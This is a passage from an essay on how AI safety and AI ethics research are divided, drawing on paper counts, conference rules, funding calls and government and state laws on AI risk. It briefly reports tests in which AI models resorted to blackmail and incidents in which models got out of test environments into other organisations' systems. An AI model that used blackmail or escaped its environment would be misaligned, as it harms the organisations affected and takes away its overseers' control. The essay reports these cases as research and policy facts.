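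Silva and Oduro also report that 11.3 per cent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 per cent of ethics papers. The model did not count catastrophic risk alone as this kind of harm, so a paper about preventing human extinction would be counted as mentioning no harm to people. And because Silva and Oduro define AI ethics as research on harms to people and groups, a high figure for ethics was almost guaranteed. The 11.3 per cent figure still shows how seldom safety researchers name the kinds of harm that ethics researchers study.

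Three topics account for 72 per cent of the safety papers. They are interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Four topics closer to catastrophe make up 28 papers between them, or 1.3 per cent:

- 14 papers on scheming and deception by models
- 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities
- 2 on control, which means limiting the damage a model could do if it worked against its developers
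- 1 on biological risk

This would surprise readers who know AI safety from newspaper stories about extinction, but it partly fits how "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had turned distant fears into ordinary technical problems.

### What Silva and Oduro measured and what they concluded

Silva and Oduro take their theory from the cultural theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were humanity in general. They conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake" rather than severity. To test this, they stated three expectations and what results would contradict each. They expected research on racial harm to remain absent from the conferences where safety was growing, safety papers to rely on evidence from models, and authors to describe racial harm as bias rather than a safety problem.

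All three expectations held. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Of 254 papers that focus on race, 3 describe the harm in safety terms. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5 per cent of the collection.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of this follows from the sorting rules, because the model classified most research on social bias in language models as ethics. They therefore also recorded the words each abstract used for the harm, regardless of the paper's label. Their best examples are several papers showing that filters for toxic language, or alignment training itself, harmed speakers of African American English. Although safety measures caused the harm, the papers described it as a fairness problem.

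These figures are solid measurements of what researchers put in their abstracts, but they don't establish why. Silva and Oduro did not measure how severe the harms were, so they can't rule out that severity influences where the boundary is drawn. They also don't report how often safety papers name other groups of people. The abstracts of 37 per cent of safety papers describe no harm at all, and most of the rest describe what a model does. The count of zero for Black communities could therefore come from researchers who rarely mentioned anybody or from researchers who thought Black people's suffering unimportant. The omission is real in both cases, but the remedies would differ. Access to companies' user data might change a habit of studying models, but it would not change a judgement about whose lives matter.

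### Why the counts disagree

The three studies overlap, yet they do not describe the same body of work.

| | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of papers | Twelve conferences | Two ethics conferences, plus a collected set of safety papers | Main programmes of ten conferences |
| Meaning of "safety" | Broad, including robustness and explanation | Broad | Narrow, centred on highly capable systems |
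| Text used to sort papers | Title and abstract | Full text for the scores | Title and abstract |
| Preprints | Left out | Included for safety | Left out |
| Forum posts | Left out | Left out | Left out |

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own collection and compared the labels. The labels matched for 81 per cent of the ethics papers. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety, Silva and Oduro gave only 27.3 per cent the same label. They classed 31 per cent as reliability, and 32 per cent as general machine learning because those papers used words such as "safe" in another sense. The two studies therefore mean much the same thing by "ethics", but their "safety papers" are mostly different papers.

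The claim that safety overtook ethics in 2025 holds for the narrow definition. Under the broad one, the two fields were about level over the whole period, with 2,874 papers matching only safety keywords and 2,959 matching only ethics keywords. Roytburg and Miller's data also lacked the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and 2025 was the year in which Silva and Oduro found the most safety research.

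Silva and Oduro's model reads only abstracts, so it misses anything that appears only later in a paper, such as the results of testing a filter on several dialects. Silva and Oduro note this limit. They also found that the model missed abstracts that imply a group without naming it, for example by referring to "dark-skinned patients".

The figure of 1.3 per cent probably understates the share of the field's research that is close to catastrophe. Silva and Oduro gave each paper only one main topic, so a study that attacked a chatbot to extract instructions for a weapon could count as red-teaming and not as biological risk. They also left out workshops, company reports and the separate programmes for datasets and benchmarks, where tests of dangerous capabilities would naturally appear. Anthropic, for instance, used its own report to publish the 2025 tests in which models resorted to blackmail.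 Work that safety researchers post only on forums is missing as well. Nobody has counted the research in these outlets, so the size of the error is unknown.

A collection of conference papers would also miss some ethics research, such as Hofmann and colleagues' 2024 study of covert prejudice, which appeared in the journal *Nature*. Books, law reviews and reports by campaign groups are missing too.

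Preprints make less difference to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's result, because their safety sample included preprints and about 95 per cent of the papers in it were still disengaged. But they did not collect posts from forums or social media, where people write faster and less politely than in papers. LeCun and Gebru's dispute, for example, took place on Twitter. The finding that silence is far more common than attack applies to research papers and may not apply to the wider argument.

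### What conferences ask of authors

Most AI researchers earn their reputations at conferences, where reviewers decide which kinds of evidence are good enough. In its guide for reviewers, FAccT (2026) tells them that "good research does not require complicated methods" and asks them not to complain that a method is too simple. It also tells them not to mark a paper down for using an older model if the paper's argument does not depend on the model. These rules suit audits, which may need only a careful comparison of error rates. They also protect a researcher who spent a year studying a deployed system while its developer released two newer ones.

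NeurIPS has several routes for submitting papers, with different standards. Authors submitting to the main programme in 2026 chose a type of contribution, such as theory or work on a specific real-world application. One type, according to NeurIPS, is for a highly original idea "with scope beyond what can be validated in a single paper". This could suit a proposal about AI systems that do not exist yet, but the organisers warn that the bar for originality and significance is high. A separate programme, which used to cover datasets and benchmarks, now treats evaluation as a research subject in its own right, and NeurIPS defines evaluation to include auditing and stress-testing. Silva and Oduro excluded such programmes, so they may have undercounted both audits and tests for dangerous capabilities.

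NeurIPS also requires authors in its main programme to address ethics. In 2020 it began to require a statement on the broader impact of each paper, and a year later it replaced the statement with a checklist. The checklist covers reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society, and NeurIPS rejects papers without one before review. A completed checklist doesn't prove that anyone thought hard about the answers. The answers do not appear in abstracts, so they did not affect Silva and Oduro's counts.

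NeurIPS reviewers who suspect that a paper could cause harm can refer it to volunteer ethics reviewers, who describe risks and suggest changes. In its call for these volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) stresses that the process is not a punishment and that the ordinary reviewers alone decide whether to accept a paper. In rare cases, the conference has rejected papers for gross violations of its code, then given the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit. FAccT, an ethics conference, also lets reviewers flag papers. Its list of concerns includes dangerous materials, warfare and safety as well as discrimination, so it already asks reviewers to watch for some of the dangers that safety researchers study.

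Both procedures deal with harm that might come from the research itself or from publishing it. The NeurIPS code of ethics, for example, covers the social and environmental impact of submitted papers. A reviewer can use it to ask the inventor of a new training method about misuse. But a paper entirely about misuse gets no extra credit under the code, and its author still has to persuade the ordinary reviewers that the work is good machine learning.

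In 2025, NeurIPS introduced a separate category for position papers, which argue for what the field should do. Authors may support their position with reasoning, experiments or a synthesis of earlier research, using methods from any discipline. But NeurIPS requires them to base claims about machine-learning systems on suitable technical research, and warns that the urgency of a position "does not justify a lack of rigorous argument in its favour". The same requirement applies to papers on extinction and papers on racism. Literature reviews are not eligible, and people must write the text themselves, using AI only for tasks such as copy-editing.

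After this programme's first year, many researchers thought it had been biased against technical subjects. The chairs, writing for NeurIPS (2026), replied that some technical papers had belonged in the main programme because they in effect argued that their authors' own method was best. The chairs also accepted that their reviewers might have leaned towards certain kinds of expertise, and began recruiting them from a pool shared with the other programmes. They wrote that standards and boundaries for position papers "are still forming", and asked every author to explain why their submission belonged in the programme.

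Authors used to be able to get around all of this by posting a paper on arXiv, the main website for computer science preprints, and letting readers judge it. In late 2025 arXiv began requiring proof that computer science reviews and position papers had been accepted by a journal or conference after peer review, according to The Decoder. The site's volunteer moderators had been receiving large numbers of such papers, many of them written with AI. NeurIPS took position papers until 6 May 2026 and announced its decisions on 24 September, so a paper submitted at the deadline could not go on arXiv for about twenty weeks unless another venue accepted it first.

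Papers that report new experiments do not face this delay. The moderators adopted the policy because of their workload, and it applies regardless of which risk a paper discusses. But it makes arguments harder to publish than benchmark results, and much of the case for taking either extinction or structural racism seriously consists of argument. Authors can still post essays on a forum or a personal website, but the three studies did not count those.

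## How funders decide which AI risks are studied

An essay costs almost nothing to post, but experiments need computers and doctoral students need salaries, so funders influence which risks people study long before a reviewer sees a paper. A funder picks a problem, writes a call for proposals, decides who may apply and who will judge, and makes awards. Researchers describe their work to match the terms of the call.

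### Choosing a problem

Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that some group needs but is left unfunded, incomplete or ignored. In early 2015 a few donors thought research on keeping advanced AI under control was a clear example. After the Puerto Rico meeting that January, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and the institute offered about $6 million of it in an open competition, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*.

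The Future of Life Institute said in the competition's rules, its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), that it wanted to fund research that would "otherwise go unperformed" because it was long-term, speculative or outside the mainstream. It told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally not be a good candidate for the NSF or for corporate research budgets.

The Future of Life Institute (2015) reported in March that about 300 applicants had asked for a total of about $100 million. It invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. In *$11M AI safety research program launched*, it announced that 37 winning teams would share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. About one applicant in eight succeeded, so a shortage of funds had probably been holding back some of this research. Some applicants must also have adapted existing projects.

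Public agencies often also want to help AI spread. When the UK government launched its Alignment Project in July 2025, it said that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption - trust". The NSF and Amazon similarly said that the projects in their joint programme on fairness would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". These aims don't make the research worse, but a researcher who suspects that a system should not be used at all would find it harder to present their project as a way to broaden acceptance.

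### What four calls asked for

The NSF–Amazon programme began in 2019, and the NSF (2021) published the terms of the programme's last competition. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) is the call for a programme the agency ran with Open Philanthropy and the Good Ventures foundation. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, covers the British fund.

| Call | Scope, in the funder's words | Planned money | Excluded, or accepted only on a condition |
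|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | "making AI more robust and/or beneficial" | About $6 million | Work to make AI more capable |
| NSF–Amazon, 2021 | "computational research focused on fairness in AI" | $7.6 million | Projects with no computational innovation |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023–24 | Systems "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence" | $20 million | Defence against adversaries, and safety gained only as a by-product of better performance |
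| Alignment Project, 2025 | "AI alignment and control" | £15 million | Privacy and software security, unless linked to AI safety and security risks |

The Future of Life Institute's list of eligible topics was much broader than its priorities. The list included unemployment, legal liability, autonomous weapons and privacy under surveillance. The institute expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education. But it gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities", and to near-term problems whose solutions would probably be first steps towards that goal. Research on surveillance by existing cameras was therefore eligible but had lower priority.

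Open Philanthropy and the NSF described the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program differently. Open Philanthropy gave it $5 million as part of its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The NSF presented it as research on systems used in settings such as medicine, criminal justice and finance. The NSF wanted researchers to prevent failures including "competently achieving unintended objectives", which restates Norbert Wiener's worry in engineering language. The wording let a donor worried about future AI and an agency worried about AI in present-day settings fund the same experiments.

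The NSF also set a standard of evidence. Applicants had to define safety precisely, state the conditions under which it would hold, and check their methods by simulation or on prototypes. Those asking for more than $800,000 had to plan experiments on an actual system, or the agency would return the proposal without review. A theoretical argument about AI that nobody has built could hardly meet this standard, and neither could interviews with people harmed by an algorithm. The NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards.

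In the fairness programme, the lead researcher had to have expertise in computer science. The NSF encouraged social scientists to join teams because statistical measures of fairness can conflict, and choosing between them is not a purely technical matter. In 2022, the NSF announced 13 projects worth up to $9.5 million, including work on speech recognition, graduate admissions and risk scores in juvenile justice. The programme therefore established bias as a research topic in computer science, but mostly as something to measure and correct.

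The Alignment Project had the most applicants. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. When the UK government (2026) announced the awards on 20 February, new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The projects draw on economics, mathematics and cognitive science as well as computing. In one, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems.

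### Choosing the judges

The NSF did not let donors choose which proposals to fund. For Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, it normally sent each proposal to three to ten outside experts, and Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could "only observe". Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. Amazon had no role in choosing the fairness projects. Rules like these stop donors from rewarding friends, but donors still help choose the research subject.

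The British fund gave its partners more influence. Experts called research sponsors reviewed first-stage applications, then spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A separate panel assessed the final versions, but each funder could also score them "according to their own criteria". Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were partners from the start. A company that can score proposals this way could favour research useful for its own products, though nothing published about the awards shows that one did.

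Help with drafting is valuable to newcomers, who may have a good idea but not know what alignment researchers expect. It also pushes proposals towards the sponsors' view of the problem.

In a small field, the same person can help run a grant programme and later work for an organisation that reviews it. Daniel Dewey was closely involved in running the Future of Life Institute's competition and then became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy said so when it reviewed the grants' progress, and added that the institute's staff had read the review before publication. Open Philanthropy was right to disclose these connections, but they mean the review was not independent.

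### Grants the NSF cancelled in 2025

A funder can also change its scope after it has made awards. On 18 April 2025 the NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, issued a new statement of priorities that ruled out most research with "more narrow impact limited to subgroups of people" defined by characteristics such as race or sex. The NSF (2025) also said that it would no longer support research to combat misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. It cancelled existing grants on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation without accusing the researchers of breaking any rules, and it refused to consider appeals.

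Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) put the first wave of NSF grant cancellations at about $328 million. By 21 May the agency had listed more than 1,700 cancellations, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). Nearly 200 of these were part of a wider action against Harvard University. About 800 came from the NSF's education directorate and nearly 300 from its social and behavioural science directorate, so most of the cancelled projects had little to do with AI.

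Some AI ethics researchers did lose federal funding, however. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a computer scientist who was studying how AI could reduce bias in medical information, and others who were helping people detect deepfakes. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for correcting misconceptions about AI. Four years earlier, the NSF had invited proposals on "potential adverse biases (including social biases)". The published totals don't separate AI ethics from other subjects, so it is unknown how much funding the field lost.

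After six University of California researchers sued, Judge Rita Lin ordered agencies in June 2025 to restore grants to the university's researchers, and the NSF reinstated 114 awards. Lin extended the order to suspended grants at the university's Los Angeles campus, Science (2025) reported. On 26 May 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld only part of the protection in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional* (2026), the judges found that cancelling grants under the president's orders against diversity programmes probably violated the First Amendment, because the aim was to suppress views the government disliked. But they reversed the protection for grants cancelled without explanation, Eslinger (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Backs Reinstating DEI Grants Nixed By Trump*. Researchers may therefore find a cancellation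 harder to challenge if the agency gives no reason than if it gives a bad one.

The ruling protects researchers at only one university system, and their grants can still be suspended. In April 2026 the NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, alleging that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. Ross (2026), in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*, notes that the agency had cancelled two of the 18 in 2025 and restored them under the court's order. The 18 grants cover many subjects, so the NSF appears to be targeting the university rather than a topic. Public grant records do not show suspensions, so it is hard to tell how common they are.

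### Relabelling

Researchers who need money describe their work in the funder's words. Once US officials had defined nanotechnology by size, chemists and materials scientists could describe their work as nanotechnology. In its *Clarification Questions* (2025) for the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute said that data privacy was relevant "if linked to AI safety and security risks". An applicant who studies privacy will look for such a link. Often a real one exists, since a model that leaks personal data may also leak information that helps an attacker.

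The American cancellations create the opposite incentive, to remove words. The NSF said that it had no list of words to avoid, but several researchers who lost grants suspected a keyword search. Ashley Dayer of Virginia Tech was studying bird feeders, and the only "diversity" in the description of the award was the diversity of birds. The project did seek to involve disabled people and people of colour, which fitted the NSF's long-standing requirement that research have a broad impact. According to the New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025), the agency used to consider how well a project would draw under-represented groups into science, so wording that had helped an application could later count against the grant.

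Relabelling does little harm if only the title changes. A researcher who used to study racial bias in speech recognition can call the same tests "reliability across accents" and publish the same error rates. Relabelling does more harm if the researcher also stops reporting results for each group to avoid attention, because nobody can then find the disparity. It also makes counts of papers harder to interpret. Some of the rapid growth in safety papers after 2023 may have come from people who found that "safety" attracted money, though no one has measured how much of the growth this explains.

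### Testing whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Companies have a similar incentive to call ordinary progress "safety". In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety, asked whether models that scored better on safety benchmarks were safer in some distinct way or simply more capable.

They first collected the scores of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. From these they calculated one capability score per model, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results that best captures the differences between models. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. If n models have no tied ranks, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

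ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a safety benchmark. The squared differences add up to 2, so the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A developer could do well on the safety benchmark just by training a more capable model.

Scores on many benchmarks rose with capability. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions; a set of questions about everyday ethics; and MT-Bench, which rates the quality of a chatbot's answers. Capability had little relation to most measures of social bias or to resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. More capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

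Ren and colleagues proposed that safety research should concentrate on goals that researchers can separate from general capability. This is boundary work, but anyone can check where the line falls by repeating their calculation. Their test also includes some subjects that a catastrophic-risk definition leaves out, such as social bias. By this standard, social bias has a better claim on safety funding than TruthfulQA, a benchmark about honesty that fails the test.

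The NSF had adopted a similar rule in 2023, when it excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as "a downstream effect" of better performance on standard tasks. The rule makes sense for a funder, since companies already pay for capability. But a property can correlate highly with capability and still be important. If more capable models make fewer dangerous medical errors, patients benefit whether or not the work counts as safety research. The correlations also describe 2024 models and could differ for later ones.

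A low correlation proves little by itself either, because random scores correlate with nothing. A funder who relied on Ren's test alone could therefore fund a benchmark whose scores are random. A larger review, *Measuring What Matters* (2025) by Andrew Bean and colleagues, suggests that this is a practical worry. In it, 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks, covering safety as well as other abilities. Only about 16 per cent of the papers behind them used statistical tests to compare models, and many did not clearly define what they claimed to measure.

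### The dispute over a few patrons

Supporters of private funding can point out that donors paid for research on catastrophic AI risk when public agencies largely ignored it. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) called the 2015 competition "an important step in the development of the nascent field". The NSF's safety programme opened eight years later, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy making up a quarter of the programme's planned budget. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened its own call for technical safety research, with about $40 million to spend.

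Bioethics offers a precedent. Muehlhauser describes how the Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, the first major institute in the field, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second, the Kennedy Institute at Georgetown University, in 1971. Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, it is "highly likely" that bioethics would have failed at the outset without money from foundations and federal agencies.

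The same history supports the critics, who object that a few patrons set the agenda. Early Kennedy Institute staff wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became the standard textbook when medical schools began to require courses on the subject. A foundation's choice of institute thus influenced what generations of doctors learned, and the doctors had little say in it.

Funding for AI safety has been at least as concentrated. Musk and Open Philanthropy together paid for the 2015 awards. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Muehlhauser notes that funders spent decades successfully promoting free-market economics, but that this strategy may work less well for ideas that don't benefit rich people. Research that makes AI easier to control also makes it easier to sell, so it may attract funders more readily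 than research on whether to build it. But funders from the technology industry do not always pay for what suits the industry. The Future of Life Institute, which began its grants with Musk's money, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

AI ethics depends on a small group of patrons too. Timnit Gebru founded an independent research institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. Ford has long supported what it calls public-interest technology, technical work that serves the public instead of a company. In November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025 a group that included many of them announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. These sums cover education, culture and advocacy as well as research, so they can't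 be compared directly with the safety grants.

Depending on one large funder is risky, whether the funder is private or a government. The FTX Future Fund became a major source of money for AI safety in 2022 and closed the same year, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute said that applications for the Alignment Project's next round would open that summer. Its web page *The Alignment Project* later said that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

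Measuring how far funders have skewed the research agenda would require comparing the proposals they funded with the ones they rejected. If outside experts judged the rejected proposals weaker, the funders were mainly selecting for quality. If the rejected proposals were equally good but concerned other risks, the critics would have a strong case. Such a study would need the funders' cooperation, because the NSF kept its reviews confidential, as did the Future of Life Institute in its 2015 competition.

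## How governments and companies write risks in or out

The UK AI Security Institute, which runs the Alignment Project, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and its original remit included bias. The renaming was one of many official decisions since 2023 about which AI risks get staff, tests and legal thresholds. Such decisions can last longer than any call for proposals, as happened with the nanotechnology clause that Congress reworded in 2003.

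### Bias and the British institute

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In the press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it promised research on "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, and mentioned tools for checking training data for bias. The international summit that ended the same day had a narrower focus on misuse and loss of control. Its organisers noted in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* that bodies such as the OECD were already working on other harms. The institute did not limit itself in this way, and announced in an early progress report that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its research on societal impacts.

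On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would instead study how AI could be used for weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would run a new team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office.

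Most of the harms on the new list involve somebody committing a crime, as the word "security" suggests. Some of them, such as fraud and abuse images, were already common, so the list did not divide present harms from distant ones. Loss of control need not involve a crime, and the press release left it out. Ten days later Kyle (2025) put it back in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them.

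Kyle also insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change. In a statement to both Houses, printed in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 press release, though it may accurately describe how most of the staff spent their time. Some research on society continued. In December 2025, *Science* published an experiment by institute researchers and others that tested how well chatbots change political opinions, with about 77,000 participants.

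Kyle's reason for leaving out bias was that his department dealt with it elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. But the challenge opened in 2023 with up to £400,000 of public money, while the taskforce that became the institute started that year with £100 million. According to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, critics feared a general turn from safety to national security. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase that may or may not include bias.

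### "Demonstrable risks" in Washington

In the United States, the vocabulary changed first. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the American AI Safety Institute, had sent its research partners a revised agreement. In the earlier version, NIST had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of partners. In the new one, it removed all three and asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

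The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would test models for national security risks and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

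"National security" explains that list better than "demonstrable" does, because a national security criterion covers a chemical weapon that no one has yet built and excludes a biased hiring tool that thousands of employers use. Discrimination was the better demonstrated risk, since researchers had been measuring it in products on sale since at least 2018, while nobody had shown that an AI model had made a chemical attack possible.

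Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its guide to managing AI risks, according to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*. Federal agencies were also to buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias". Bias therefore remained an official concern, but the word now referred mainly to a model's politics.

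In May 2026 NIST took "Safety" out of the name of its research consortium too, and announced six task groups. One has "Bias Effects" in its title, but NIST describes the group's subjects as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, and its goal as making language models usable for intelligence analysis. Another, on chemical and biological security, restarts a group from the old consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that the agency had never published records of the consortium's meetings or results, so it is hard to say what the change ended.

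Secrecy is also a problem in the federal government's reviews of new models. On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary process in which developers work with the government on what Rosen and O'Brien call the security implications of more capable models (*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking him to publish the framework for this process (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell which risks the framework leaves out until they can read it.

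### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a two-page accord, which is public. Its title refers to "Super Intelligence", but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that this is simply Trump's preferred name for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of the board oversees everyone. The named risks are cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should also ensure their models do not hack or enter other systems "in unintended ways".

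That last phrase adds a form of lost control, which CAISI's 2025 list did not include. Mascellino connects this addition to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. Documented failures seem to have widened the official list, although decades of documented discrimination had not.

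The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to form their internal teams and hire auditors.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, does create legal duties. It applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most heavily to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and then follow it. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a foreseeable and material risk as catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

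- The model would materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or commit a cyberattack or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

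The conditions can exclude very large harms. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to millions of people might contribute to hundreds of deaths, but in separate incidents and through none of the listed behaviours. The law also excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere and lawful federal government activity.

Legislators narrowed the bill as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists 13 groups of changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators removed the independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they actually caused harm. However, the final bill covers somewhat smaller disasters, because its threshold is 50 people, down from the 100 that the committee recorded in an earlier draft.

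New York followed with the RAISE Act. In December 2025 its threshold for "critical harm" was 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that some of its main definitions now match California's. In Wiley's summary, a model that evades control counts only if it does so in a way "that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This definition of catastrophic risk is partly circular, and developers will have to interpret it.

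Defenders of these laws value them mainly as a source of information. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that governments face a dilemma, because acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that can guide later laws. The argument is sound for the risks on the list, but a law that collects evidence only on those risks will give future legislators nothing new about the others. SB 53 requires a yearly review, starting by January 2027, of its definitions of "frontier model" and the two classes of developer, but not of "catastrophic risk".

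### The European list and the dispute over it

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk more broadly. Such a risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right, so the definition can include discrimination. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

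The Code has two routes by which a risk gets attention. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people making important decisions

Beyond the four named risks, the company makes its own list of other possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and decides which are systemic. For those, as for the named four, it tests the model, sets a limit on acceptable risk and adds safeguards until the model is within that limit. It can skip these steps for any risk it decides is not systemic.

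The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination on its main list of systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved it to a second list of risks that companies might consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission that this made protection of fundamental rights voluntary, and that Parliament had never intended this. Supporters of the shorter list could reply that the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to highly capable models, while a simple program can reject women's job applications just as unfairly as an advanced one.

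Both sides had a point. The definition names fundamental rights, so the legislators must have expected some risks to those rights to qualify, but ordinary hiring bias may not be specific enough to advanced models. The final text was a partial concession. It requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but it lets them decide which risks qualify, and they have an obvious interest in finding fewer.

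### Company frameworks and two exceptions

Frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers name the dangerous capabilities that trigger safeguards, came before most of these laws. A company decides in advance what level of capability would be dangerous, tests each new model for it, and promises stronger safeguards if the model reaches that level. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological or similar weapon.

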